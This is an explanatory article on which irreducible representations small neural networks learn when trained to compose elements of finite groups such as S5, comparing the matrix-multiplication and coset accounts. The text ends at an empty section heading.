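# Which irreducible representations neural networks learn when trained on finite group composition

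## Composing permutations and the irreducible representations of S5

Researchers use group composition, a family of small training tasks, to study how neural networks reach their solutions. A network receives two elements of a finite group, a mathematical system in which any two elements combine to give a third, and has to output their product. The simplest of these tasks is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. A harder one uses the group S5, whose elements are the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, and where the order of the two inputs matters.

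The tasks appeal to researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out from a trained network's weights what algorithm it runs, because mathematicians already know the parts from which a solution could be built. These parts are the group's irreducible representations, or irreps, which are ways of representing the group's elements as matrices that cannot be broken into smaller representations. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks on seven groups and concluded that the networks use irreps to compute products, and that networks differing only in their random starting weights often learn different ones. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, later proved for a simplified network that training drives each neuron to a single irrep. Published explanations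 disagree about why a network learns one irrep rather than another, though they all rely on the same small body of group theory.

### Groups and permutations

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements into a third. The rule must be associative, so that (ab)c equals a(bc). The set must contain an identity element e, which changes nothing (ae = ea = a), and every element a must have an inverse a⁻¹ that undoes it (aa⁻¹ = e). The definition does not require ab to equal ba, and groups in which the two are always equal are called abelian. One example is the numbers 0 to 11 under clock addition, which form a cyclic group, so called because repeatedly adding 1 reaches every element. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) uses the symmetries of a triangle as an example of a non-abelian group: rotating the triangle and then reflecting it leaves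 the corners in different places from reflecting it first.

S5 is of this second kind. Its elements are the 5! = 120 permutations of five objects, usually written as cycles. For example, (1 2 3) sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 back to 1, and leaves 4 and 5 alone. The product ab means "apply b, then a". Let a = (1 2) and b = (2 3). Under ab, 1 stays put and then goes to 2, 2 goes to 3 and stays there, and 3 goes to 2 and then to 1, so ab = (1 2 3). Under ba, 1 goes to 2 and then to 3, 3 stays put and then goes to 2, and 2 goes to 1 and stays there, so ba = (1 3 2), which rotates the three objects in the opposite direction.

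Both ab and ba are 3-cycles (a single cycle of length three), because ba is ab with the objects relabelled. Permutations that differ only by a relabelling form a conjugacy class, and S5 has seven classes, one for each possible combination of cycle lengths. Arbital's *Conjugacy classes of the symmetric group on five elements* counts the permutations in each class. A 5-cycle can be written with object 1 first and the other four in any order, so there are 4! = 24 of them. A 3-cycle is determined by a choice of three objects out of five (10 ways) and one of two directions, so there are 20.

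Chughtai and colleagues made S5 their main case because every finite group is isomorphic to a group of permutations (Cayley's theorem). An account of how networks compose permutations would therefore, in principle, cover all finite groups.

### The task and the network

The network receives a and b as two one-hot vectors, each with 120 entries that are all 0 except for a single 1 marking the element. These vectors don't encode how a permutation rearranges five objects. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on S5 and various kinds of modular arithmetic. They compare the task to a Sudoku, because the symbols are arbitrary and a network can learn about each one only from how it combines with the others. There are 120 × 120 = 14,400 ordered pairs, each with one correct answer out of 120. Chughtai and colleagues trained on 40% of the pairs (5,760) and tested on the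 remaining 8,640.

Their main network is small, with one look-up table for the left input, another for the right, since order matters, and a hidden layer of 128 neurons. Each neuron passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A last linear step turns the neurons' outputs into 120 raw scores, called logits, one for each candidate answer. The program converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so only the differences between logits matter. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability, so a network that gives all 120 candidates equal probability has a loss of ln 120, about 4.79. The proof by He and colleagues concerns a simpler version, in which each neuron squares its input and training uses the whole table, with nothing held back for testing.

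The seed is the number from which a program derives a run's random choices, above all its starting weights, so two runs that differ only in seed have the same task and architecture but start from different weights. Weight decay shrinks every weight towards zero at each training step. Chughtai and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay strength of 1, so decay removes a thousandth of each weight per step, and a weight that received no other updates would halve in about 700 steps. Over the 250,000 steps of a run, the network can keep only the weights that continue to lower the loss, and solutions that need less total weight have an advantage.

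### Grokking

Networks trained on part of a multiplication table often answer the training pairs perfectly but fail on the others for thousands of steps, before accuracy on the unseen pairs climbs to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues reported this effect and called it grokking. In their most extreme example, division modulo 97, the network fit the training half of the table almost perfectly within 1,000 steps but took close to a million to do as well on the rest.

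The networks trained on S5 fitted the training pairs after 1,000 to 10,000 updates under every optimisation method tested. The time they took to generalise varied far more. When the training set held about 25–30% of the table, removing 1% of the training data increased the median time to generalisation by 40–50%. Weight decay helped more than any other intervention, and it more than halved the amount of data the network needed compared with most of them.

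Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, traced the delay to the overall size of the weights. Plotted against that size, training loss is typically L-shaped and test loss U-shaped, so a network with large weights can have minimal training loss but high test loss. On this account, weight decay slowly shrinks the weights until test loss reaches its minimum. They used the idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it from algorithmic tasks, which is decent evidence that weight size is part of the cause.

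Chughtai and colleagues consistently observed grokking on S5 across 50 seeds. In the run they analysed most closely, the network memorised its training pairs in the first 2,000 passes through the data, and the sum of its squared weights peaked at the end of that phase. From then until about pass 87,000, a general solution formed while the test loss stayed flat. The test loss then improved suddenly between passes 87,000 and 120,000, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. Much of the process that determines which solution a network adopts therefore happens before its test accuracy changes.

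### From group elements to matrices

A representation assigns an invertible square matrix ρ(g) to every group element g so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements: ρ(ab) = ρ(a)ρ(b). The identity element therefore gets the identity matrix, and the inverse of g gets the inverse of ρ(g). A representation of dimension d uses d × d matrices.

The trivial and sign representations are both one-dimensional. The trivial representation assigns 1 to every permutation. The sign representation assigns +1 to permutations that take an even number of swaps and −1 to those that take an odd number. For example, the swaps (1 2) and (2 3) each get −1, and their product (1 2 3), which takes two swaps, gets (−1)(−1) = +1. Because numbers commute, a one-dimensional representation always gives ab and ba the same value, so it takes larger matrices to distinguish (1 2 3) from (1 3 2), the product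 of the same two swaps in the opposite order.

Permutations of five objects have an obvious matrix representation. Each object corresponds to a basis vector, and the matrix of a permutation g maps each object's vector to the vector of the object that g sends it to. This 5 × 5 matrix has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying these matrices corresponds to composing the permutations, but the representation is reducible. Every permutation fixes the sum of the five basis vectors, because it only reorders the terms, so the representation is trivial along that direction. The vectors whose five coordinates add up to zero form a four-dimensional space, which every permutation also maps to itself. The 4 × 4 matrices that describe the action on this space are the standard representation.

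If e₁ to e₅ are the five basis vectors, then e₁ − e₂, e₂ − e₃, e₃ − e₄ and e₄ − e₅ form a basis for the smaller space. The swap (1 2) negates e₁ − e₂, sends e₂ − e₃ to e₁ − e₃ = (e₁ − e₂) + (e₂ − e₃), and leaves the other two unchanged. Its matrix in this basis therefore has diagonal entries −1, 1, 1, 1.

A representation is irreducible when the only subspaces that all of its matrices map to themselves are zero and the whole space. The standard representation is irreducible, but the representation by permutation matrices is not. By Maschke's theorem, every representation of a finite group splits into irreducible representations (irreps), so in suitable coordinates its matrices consist of separate blocks along the diagonal. The 5 × 5 permutation matrices split into a block of size 1 and a block of size 4.

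### The seven irreps of S5

The character of a representation is the function that takes each group element to the trace of its matrix, the sum of the diagonal entries. The trace of a permutation matrix is the number of objects that stay in place, and removing the fixed direction subtracts 1, so the character of the standard irrep is the number of fixed objects minus 1. The swap (1 2) leaves three objects in place, so its character is 3 − 1 = 2, which agrees with the diagonal −1, 1, 1, 1. A character has the same value on all permutations of one cycle type, and S5 has seven cycle types, so seven numbers specify each character completely.

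A finite group has as many irreps as conjugacy classes, if one allows complex matrices, and S5 therefore has seven. The squares of their dimensions add up to the size of the group, 120. Trivial, sign and standard are three of the seven, and multiplying every standard matrix by the permutation's sign gives a fourth, standard-sign. Together they account for 1 + 1 + 16 + 16 = 34, which leaves 86 for the other three. Blair (2009), in *Character table of S5*, finds the missing dimensions with a parity argument. A swap done twice is the identity, so its matrix has only +1 and −1 as eigenvalues, and an odd number of those cannot sum to zero. Multiplying an odd-dimensional irrep by the sign therefore changes its character on swaps and yields a different irrep of the same size, so odd dimensions come in pairs. Three even squares cannot make 86, which is not a multiple of 4. Two of the missing irreps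 must then form an odd pair, and 2a² + c² = 86 has only one solution in positive whole numbers, a = 5 and c = 6. The full list of dimensions is 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, and

1 + 1 + 16 + 16 + 25 + 25 + 36 = 120.

The 24 five-cycles fall into six families of four, each made up of the non-identity powers of one cycle. Relabelling the five objects permutes these families. If we write these permutations as 6 × 6 matrices and remove the fixed direction, as before, we get a five-dimensional irrep, and multiplying it by the sign gives the other. Chughtai and colleagues call the two 5d-a and 5d-b but don't give a construction, so which label goes with which row is a matter of convention. The irrep 6d describes how permutations act on pairs of directions in the standard irrep's four-dimensional space. It has dimension six because there are six ways to choose two directions out of four.

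Groupprops' *Linear representation theory of symmetric group:S5*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of group theory, gives the complete character table:

| | identity | (1 2) | (1 2)(3 4) | (1 2 3) | (1 2 3)(4 5) | (1 2 3 4 5) | (1 2 3 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Permutations of this type** | 1 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 30 |
| trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| sign | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
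| standard | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| standard-sign | 4 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 5d-a | 5 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 5d-b | 5 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6d | 6 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

### Peaks, faithfulness and orthogonality

No entry in a row exceeds the first, which is the representation's dimension d because the trace of the d × d identity matrix is d. The same holds for every finite group. Applying any element of S5 120 times gives the identity, so every eigenvalue of its matrix has absolute value 1. The trace is the sum of the d eigenvalues, so it cannot exceed d, and it equals d only if every eigenvalue is 1, in which case the matrix is the identity.

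This gives a way to find a product. If c is a candidate for ab, then abc⁻¹ is the identity exactly when c = ab, so the character of abc⁻¹ is highest for the right answer. Chughtai and colleagues argue that trained networks use this method. The irreps differ in how far the right answer outscores the others. Under the standard irrep, the right answer scores 4, and the best wrong answers, the ten that differ from it by one swap, score 2. Multiplying by the sign turns that 2 into −2, so the best wrong answers under standard-sign score only 1. The best wrong answers also score 1 under both five-dimensional irreps and under 6d, where the right answer scores 5 and 6 respectively.

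The trivial and sign irreps cannot single out the right answer because they are not faithful. A representation is faithful if it gives different elements different matrices, or equivalently, if only the identity element gets the identity matrix. The character table shows which irreps are faithful, because an element gets the identity matrix exactly when its character equals the dimension. In the rows for standard, standard-sign, 5d-a, 5d-b and 6d, the dimension appears only in the first column, and *Symmetric group on 5 letters*, a reference page hosted at the University of Bristol, marks those five as faithful. The sign irrep assigns +1 to all 60 even permutations, so a network that relied on it alone could rule out half of the 120 candidates but would have to guess among the other half.

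The rows of the table are also orthogonal, meaning that if you multiply two different rows entry by entry, weight each product by the number of permutations in its column, and add the results, you get zero. For standard and 5d-a the sum is 20 + 20 + 0 − 20 − 20 + 0 + 0 = 0. The same calculation for a row with itself gives 120. For the standard irrep the sum is 16 + 40 + 0 + 20 + 20 + 24 + 0 = 120, and since only irreps give exactly 120, this confirms that the four-dimensional space left over from the permutation matrices does not split further. If a network's logits are a mixture of several characters, orthogonality lets a researcher measure the contribution of each irrep separately.

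### The group Fourier transform

The same idea applies to individual matrix entries as well as characters, and to weights as well as logits. The 120 weights that link one neuron to the 120 possible left inputs form a function f on the group, with one number per element. The group Fourier transform splits f into one d × d matrix per irrep, which is the average over all g of f(g)ρ(g⁻¹). The squares of the dimensions add up to 120, so the transform turns 120 numbers into 120 numbers. It loses no information, because f(g) is the sum over all irreps of d times the trace of the product of that irrep's transform matrix and ρ(g). Marchetti and colleagues describe the transform as a change of basis. For the cyclic group of n elements, the irreps over the complex numbers are all one-dimensional. They are the functions e^(2πikg/n), whose real and imaginary parts are a cosine and a sine that complete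 k full waves over the n elements. The group Fourier transform is then the ordinary discrete Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies. In S5, irreps replace frequencies, and each has a matrix instead of a single amplitude.

At the start of training, a neuron's weights are random, with no bias toward any of the 120 directions, so each irrep's expected share of them depends only on how many of the 120 numbers are in its block. Chughtai and colleagues give that share as d²/120, where d is the irrep's dimension. The sign irrep starts with less than 1% of the weights, each four-dimensional irrep with 13%, each five-dimensional irrep with 21%, and 6d with 30%.

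## The claim that networks compose group elements by multiplying matrices

In the S5 network that Chughtai and colleagues examined most closely, the sign and standard irreps together accounted for about 14% of the input weights before training and practically all of them afterwards. To explain this, they propose that the network runs an algorithm they call group composition via representations (GCR), in which it stores a matrix for each input, multiplies the two matrices, and finds the group element whose matrix matches the product.

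### The algorithm

GCR works with any representation ρ of dimension d, and it has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
3. For each candidate answer c, multiply ρ(ab) by ρ(c⁻¹) and take the trace. The result is the character of abc⁻¹, written χ(abc⁻¹), and it becomes the logit for c.

Step 3 works because a character peaks at the identity. The score also measures how close ρ(c) is to ρ(ab). In a suitable basis, the inverse of every matrix ρ(g) is its transpose, and the squares of its entries add up to d. The sum of the squared differences between the entries of ρ(ab) and ρ(c) is then

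‖ρ(ab) − ρ(c)‖² = d + d − 2 tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)) = 2d − 2χ(abc⁻¹).

The score increases as ρ(c) gets closer to ρ(ab). The right answer gets the maximum score, d, because its matrix equals ρ(ab).

In the earlier example, a = (1 2) and b = (2 3), and their product ab is (1 2 3). With the standard irrep, c = (1 2 3) scores 4 because abc⁻¹ is the identity. The swap c = (1 2) scores 2 because abc⁻¹ is the swap (1 3). The product in the wrong order, c = (1 3 2), scores 1 because abc⁻¹ is a 3-cycle.

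The first and third steps are easy for a neural network. The inputs are one-hot vectors, so the network can look up a matrix by storing its entries as weights. The third step is linear, since the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹) is a sum of d² terms, each an entry of ρ(ab) times an entry of ρ(c⁻¹). The entries of ρ(c⁻¹) don't depend on the inputs, so the output weights can hold them. The second step is hard because it multiplies two quantities that both vary with the input, and a layer of neurons can only add its inputs and then apply a fixed function to the sum.

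A network can run GCR with several irreps at once and add up the scores. Every irrep gives the right answer its maximum score, so the right answer still has the highest total, while wrong answers that score high under one irrep often score low under another.

### Modular addition as a special case

The algorithm generalises one that Nanda, Chan and colleagues found in a one-layer transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113, described in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They concluded that the network turns the inputs a and b into sines and cosines at a few frequencies w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number. It then combines these into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), and gives each candidate answer c a logit made up of terms cos(w(a + b − c)), which peak when c is the right sum.

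This is GCR for the cyclic group of 113 elements. Over the real numbers, the group's non-trivial complex irreps combine in pairs to give 56 two-dimensional irreps, one for each k from 1 to 56. The matrix for the number x rotates the plane through the angle wx, with rows (cos wx, −sin wx) and (sin wx, cos wx). Multiplying the matrices for a and b gives a rotation through w(a + b). The top-left entry of the product is cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), which equals cos(w(a + b)) by the cosine addition formula. The trace of a rotation matrix is twice the cosine of its angle, so the character for a + b − c is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), which matches the logits that Nanda and colleagues found, up to a constant factor.

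Their network used five frequencies. A sum of five cosines, one per frequency, explained 95% of the variance of its logits. Replacing the logits with this sum reduced the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

One frequency would be enough in principle, since each of these irreps is faithful, but the margin would be tiny. For every k there is a wrong answer whose rotation differs from the right one by 1/113 of a full turn, and it scores 2cos(2π/113), or about 1.997, against 2 for the right answer. These close wrong answers differ from one frequency to the next, so adding frequencies widens the margin. When Chughtai and colleagues trained their own non-transformer network on the same group, it learned between 10 and 15 of these irreps, depending on the seed. With the standard irrep of S5, the right answer scores 4 and the closest wrong answer scores 2, so there is much less need for additional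 irreps.

More recent work extends the cyclic case to multiplication modulo a prime. Earlier analyses of networks trained on this task had found a mixture of all frequencies and suggested a different, less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to the choice of Fourier transform, which used the irreps of addition. The non-zero numbers modulo a prime form a cyclic group under multiplication. Modulo 7, for example, they are all powers of 3, so one can multiply 2 = 3² by 6 = 3³ by adding the exponents to get 3⁵ = 5. The networks' weights again concentrate on a few frequencies when analysed with the irreps of this multiplicative group. Weights can therefore look chaotic if a researcher analyses them with the irreps of a group other than the one whose operation the network has learned.

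### The main S5 network

In the main S5 network, each look-up table assigns 256 numbers to every permutation. The network joins the two lists into one of 512 numbers, and a linear layer without bias terms (added constants) feeds these to the 128 neurons. Nothing non-linear happens between the tables and the neurons, so one can merge the two stages and write the logit for candidate c as

logit(c) = Σᵢ uᵢ(c) · ReLU(lᵢ(a) + rᵢ(b)).

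Here ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and the sum runs over all 128 neurons. Each neuron i therefore has three functions on the group, one each for the left input, the right input and the output. The group Fourier transform can split each function into irreps.

Chughtai and colleagues trained the networks with AdamW, a common form of gradient descent, making one update per pass through all the training pairs (an epoch). They repeated the experiment with 32 to 256 neurons. The smaller networks often failed to generalise, but the same tests showed that those that succeeded consistently used GCR.

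### Evidence from the logits and weights

If a network runs GCR, its logits should be a weighted sum of characters, which one can test without looking inside the network. Chughtai and colleagues correlated all 1,728,000 logits (120 candidates for each of the 14,400 pairs) with the scores that each irrep's character would give. They call this correlation the logit similarity, and an irrep is a key representation if its logit similarity exceeds 0.005. In the main network, the similarity was 0.767 for the standard irrep, 0.509 for the sign irrep and zero for the other four non-trivial irreps. Because characters are orthogonal, the squares of the two similarities can be added, so the two irreps together explain 84.8% of the variance of the logits. Replacing the logits with the best mixture of the two characters reduced the test loss by 70%.

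The sign irrep complements the standard irrep. Under the standard irrep alone, the ten highest-scoring wrong candidates are each one swap away from the right answer. They have the opposite parity to the right answer, so the sign irrep lowers their scores. In the proportions measured here, about two parts sign to three parts standard, they score below the twenty candidates that differ from the right answer by a 3-cycle. The gap between the right answer and the best wrong one grows from 2 units to 3, where a unit is the weight on the standard character.

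The same two irreps account for most of the variance in the network's weights. A table with one row for each of the 120 permutations can vary in up to 120 independent directions, but the trained tables use only 17, which correspond to the 16 matrix entries of the standard irrep and the single entry of the sign irrep. In the tables for the left and right inputs, the standard irrep accounts for 93.0% of the variance and the sign irrep for 6.95%, with no measurable remainder. In the output weights, the shares are 84.5% and 9.58%, and 5.96% lies outside both irreps. The architecture doesn't force the three sets of weights to use the same irreps, so their agreement is good evidence that they belong to one mechanism.

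The neurons also divide by irrep. Seven respond only to the signs of the two inputs, 119 respond only to the standard irrep, and two never activate. The output weights divide in nearly the same way. The sign irrep accounts for 99.9% of the variance in the sign neurons' output weights, and the standard irrep accounts for 93.4% of the variance in the standard neurons'. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) later trained 100 networks on S5 and confirmed that each neuron uses a single irrep (*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*).

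### How four neurons multiply two signs

For the sign irrep, the network has to multiply s, the sign of a, by t, the sign of b, where each is +1 or −1. The product st is the sign of ab. The neurons can only add and apply ReLU, but four are enough to compute st. The table gives their outputs for each combination of signs.

| s | t | ReLU(s + t) | ReLU(−s − t) | ReLU(s − t) | ReLU(−s + t) | First two minus last two |
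|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

Each neuron detects one combination of signs. Adding the outputs of the first two neurons and subtracting those of the last two gives 2st for every pair of inputs. The output weights then multiply this by the sign of c, so candidates of the right parity gain 2 and the others lose 2.

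The subtraction is necessary because exactly one of the four neurons is on at any time and their plain sum is always 2. Chughtai and colleagues print the formula as a plain sum, but the minus signs follow from their description of the output weights. The neurons that detect equal signs have output weights proportional to the sign of c⁻¹, which is also the sign of c, and those that detect opposite signs have weights proportional to its negative. The main network has seven of these neurons, two each of three types and one of the fourth. That single neuron appears to be shared by two copies of the circuit.

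The circuit also explains why Chughtai and colleagues found that the signs of a, b and ab each accounted for 33.3% of the variance in the sign neurons' outputs. If s and t are the signs of a and b, each ±1, then ReLU(s + t) equals ½(1 + s + t + st), and the other three neurons follow the same formula with some signs flipped. The terms s, t and st have equal weight, so each contributes a third of the variance. Combining the neurons cancels s and t and leaves only the product st, which is the sign of ab.

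Wu and colleagues found a version in their own networks that uses only the last two neurons in the table. The expression 1 − ReLU(s − t) − ReLU(−s + t) also equals st, and the 1 comes from the bias in their networks' output layer.

### Evidence from the standard neurons and ablations

The standard neurons have to do the same for 4 × 4 matrices, which is much harder to follow. To look for the product in the neurons' outputs, Chughtai and colleagues treated each of the 16 entries of ρ(ab) as a function of the pair (a, b) and projected the outputs onto these functions. After a change of basis, they recovered the standard matrices for every product with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸. The same procedure recovered nothing for irreps the network had not learned.

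To test whether the network depends on these quantities, they ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace part of a network and measure the effect on the loss. For comparison, random guessing gives a loss of about 4.79.

| Change to the main network | Loss |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Remove the standard irrep's ρ(ab) from the neurons' outputs | 7.55 |
| Remove the sign irrep's ρ(ab) from the neurons' outputs | 0.0009 |
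| Replace the neurons' outputs with exact entries of ρ(ab) | 7.00 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the 17 directions of the two irreps in the output weights | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Keep only the rest of the output weights | 4.80 |
| Remove the standard character from the logits | 7.23 |
| Remove the sign character from the logits | 0.0006 |
| Remove both characters from the logits | 7.60 |

Without the standard irrep, the network did worse than chance, which means it gave confident wrong answers. Removing the parts of the neurons' outputs that depend on a alone or b alone made no difference, as one would expect if only the product matters. Replacing the neurons' outputs with exact matrix entries reduced the loss by 70%. If the network used some other method that merely resembled GCR, this replacement would probably have done some harm.

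Removing the sign irrep also raises the loss by about as much as expected. Without it, the gap between the right answer and the best wrong one shrinks from 3 units to 2. Loss falls roughly exponentially as this gap grows, so the change should raise a loss of around 10⁻⁶ to around 10⁻⁴. The measured values were 0.0006 and 0.0009.

Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, tested the importance of irreps by building one in before training. They restricted the look-up tables and output weights of an S5 network to the 16 dimensions of a single faithful four-dimensional irrep and trained it as usual. The restricted networks reached 95% accuracy on unseen pairs after a median of 150 steps, compared with 64,050 steps for unrestricted ones. The restricted networks generalised before they had finished fitting the training pairs, which took 220 steps. Networks restricted to a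 random set of 16 dimensions got only 14% of the training pairs right, so the small number of dimensions was not the cause of the speedup. Networks restricted to half of the irrep's dimensions reached only 23.4% accuracy on unseen pairs.

Jeong and colleagues also removed every faithful irrep, which left the networks with only the parity of their inputs. These networks got 149 of the 8,640 test pairs right, close to the one in sixty expected from parity alone. The two experiments are strong causal evidence that a network of this kind solves the task through faithful irreps, and that most of the delay in grokking is the time it takes to find one. They don't show what the neurons do with the irrep.

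### Other groups and architectures

Chughtai and colleagues ran the same tests on seven groups: S5, two cyclic groups, the symmetries of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, the 720 permutations of six objects (S6), and the 60 even permutations of five objects (A5). For each group they trained four networks of the main type and four one-layer transformers, and they concluded that all 56 implement GCR.

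In the main type of network, the key representations explained on average at least 99% of the variance of the input weights and at least 93% of the variance of the output weights for every group. Removing the key representations' ρ(ab) terms from the neurons raised the average loss to between 6 and 12, well above the loss from random guessing.

The reverse test keeps only those terms and discards everything else in the neurons' outputs. Its results were more mixed. For the five non-cyclic groups, it lowered these networks' average loss, as it did for the main network. For addition modulo 113, it raised the average loss from about 0.00002 to 0.007. The higher loss is still far below chance level, but the increase suggests that these networks get some of their accuracy from parts of the neurons' outputs that GCR does not use.

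### Gaps in the case for multiplication

Chughtai and colleagues report several results that fit their account less well. The entries of ρ(ab), which the network is supposed to compute, account for only 11.3% of the variance of the standard neurons' outputs. Terms that depend only on a account for 39.6%, terms that depend only on b account for 37.1%, and none of these explains the remaining 12.1%. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that this remainder is a by-product of multiplying with a single layer of ReLUs, and report that removing it does no harm.

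The fit to the logits also varies considerably between runs. In their table of four S5 networks of the main type, the characters explain 39%, 59%, 60% and 85% of the variance. They explain 34–64% for S6 and 44–51% for A5, compared with 93–98% for addition modulo 113. The researchers attribute the poorer fits to ReLUs, which can only approximate the matrix product, so the output weights also pick up some of the unwanted terms. The S5 run with the worst fit supports this explanation to some extent. When they kept only the ρ(ab) terms of its neurons, the loss fell from 3.14 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.52 × 10⁻⁷, so the parts that GCR leaves out were raising the loss. Even so, sums of characters explain only 39% of the variance in that network's logits.

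A more serious gap is that nobody has shown how the standard neurons would carry out the multiplication. Chughtai and colleagues offer a recipe for multiplying two numbers that are each −1, 0 or 1, as most of the matrix entries are. It amounts to

xy = ReLU(|x + y| − 1) − ReLU(|x − y| − 1).

Each of the two terms takes a pair of neurons, one for when the quantity between the bars is positive and one for when it is negative, so a single product needs four. The recipe works, but the main network has no bias terms to supply the −1s, and it has too few neurons. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices in the ordinary way takes 64 products of entries, which would need 256 neurons, and the network has 119. Chughtai and colleagues expect it to use a more efficient method and mention Strassen's algorithm, which takes only 49 products, but these would still need 196 neurons. The difficulty is partly specific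 to ReLU. Two neurons that square their inputs can multiply any two numbers, because xy = ¼((x + y)² − (x − y)²), and the simplified network in the proof by He and colleagues has neurons of this kind.

Recovering ρ(ab) from the neurons doesn't show that the network multiplies matrices. If a network's logits follow the standard character of abc⁻¹, the entries of ρ(ab) must be weighted sums of the last hidden layer's outputs, because the logits are themselves weighted sums of those outputs. This is true however the neurons compute them. The recovered matrices and most of the ablations therefore support the first and last steps of GCR, storing the matrices and scoring by characters, much better than they support the multiplication step in between.

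Wu and colleagues similarly criticize the account for treating the ReLU computation as a black box. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the S5 experiment and found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the sign irrep. They attribute the networks' use of irreps to cosets instead.

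## The rival account based on cosets, and a proposed unification

Stander and colleagues based their conclusions about cosets on 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 trained on S6, using the same architecture and training settings as Chughtai and colleagues. They argue that a network computes many simple facts about the product, such as whether it sends object 5 to object 1, and then outputs the one permutation that fits them all.

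### Subgroups and cosets

A subgroup is a subset of a group that is itself a group under the same rule. The 24 permutations in S5 that leave object 5 in place form a subgroup, H₅, because composing two of them also leaves 5 in place. Multiplying every element of H₅ on the left by a permutation g gives the left coset gH₅. Each product leaves 5 in place and then applies g, so gH₅ consists of the 24 permutations that send 5 to the same object as g does. Since 5 can be sent to any of five objects, there are five left cosets, which divide S5 into equal parts. Right cosets come from multiplying on the right instead. The right cosets of H₁, the subgroup that leaves object 1 in place, group permutations by which object they send to 1.

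The even permutations also form a subgroup, A5, whose two cosets are the even and the odd permutations. If we know which cosets a and b are in, we know the coset of ab. For example, an even permutation times an odd one is always odd. Stander and colleagues interpret the sign neurons this way. But A5 is the only useful subgroup of S5 with this property. For example, knowing where a and b each send object 5 is usually not enough to work out where ab sends it.

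The networks get around this by using a different subgroup for each input. The product ab sends 5 to 1 exactly when b sends 5 to some object k and a sends k to 1. The network therefore needs the left coset of H₅ that contains b and the right coset of H₁ that contains a. The two subgroups are conjugate, which means relabelling the objects turns one into the other.

### One neuron of the coset circuit

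Stander and colleagues illustrate the circuit with a neuron for this pair of subgroups. It receives one number from each input:

| Object k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the left input, if a sends k to 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| From the right input, if b sends 5 to k | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The neuron adds the two numbers and applies ReLU. If both inputs involve the same k, the numbers cancel. For example, if a = (1 2) and b = (2 5), then b sends 5 to 2 and a sends 2 to 1, so the sum is 2 − 2 = 0. The product is (1 2 5), which sends 5 to 1. In the running example, where a = (1 2) and b = (2 3), a still contributes 2, but b leaves 5 in place and contributes 4. The neuron outputs 6, and the product (1 2 3) does not send 5 to 1.

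There are 25 combinations of cosets. The sum is zero in five of them, positive in ten and negative in ten, and ReLU turns the negative sums into zero as well. A positive output therefore means that ab does not send 5 to 1, but an output of zero leaves both possibilities open. A second neuron with all the signs reversed is positive for the ten combinations with negative sums, so both neurons output zero only when ab sends 5 to 1. Whenever either neuron is active, the output weights lower the scores of the 24 candidates that send 5 to 1.

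The same construction works for any objects i and j, with H₁ and H₅ replaced by Hᵢ and Hⱼ. The 25 choices of (i, j) correspond to the 25 entries of the permutation matrix of ab, which together determine the product.

### Why characters would appear either way

Stander and colleagues argue that a network that only compared cosets would also have logits that correlate with the characters of irreps.

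Suppose we score a candidate c by counting how many of these cosets contain both c and ab. This count is the number of objects that c and ab send to the same place, which is also the number that c⁻¹ab fixes. The permutation abc⁻¹ has the same cycle type as c⁻¹ab, so it fixes the same number of objects. The standard character is that number minus 1, so the coset count is χ(abc⁻¹) + 1. For example, if ab = (1 2 3), the candidate (1 2) agrees with ab on objects 1, 4 and 5, so it shares three cosets with ab and has a character score of 2.

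Stander and colleagues prove a more general result. The group permutes the cosets of any subgroup H, which gives a representation by permutation matrices that splits into irreps. If this representation contains only the trivial irrep and one other, the count of shared cosets depends only on those two irreps and tends to correlate with the character of the nontrivial one. H₅ meets this condition, and its nontrivial irrep is the standard irrep.

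The weights follow the same rule. Any function that is constant on the left cosets of H₅ has a group Fourier transform that is zero outside the trivial and standard irreps. The transform alone would therefore show weights concentrated on the standard irrep whether or not the network stored that irrep's matrices. This argument removes much of the support that the logits and weights gave to matrix multiplication, but it doesn't show that the networks use cosets instead.

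### Evidence from the trained networks

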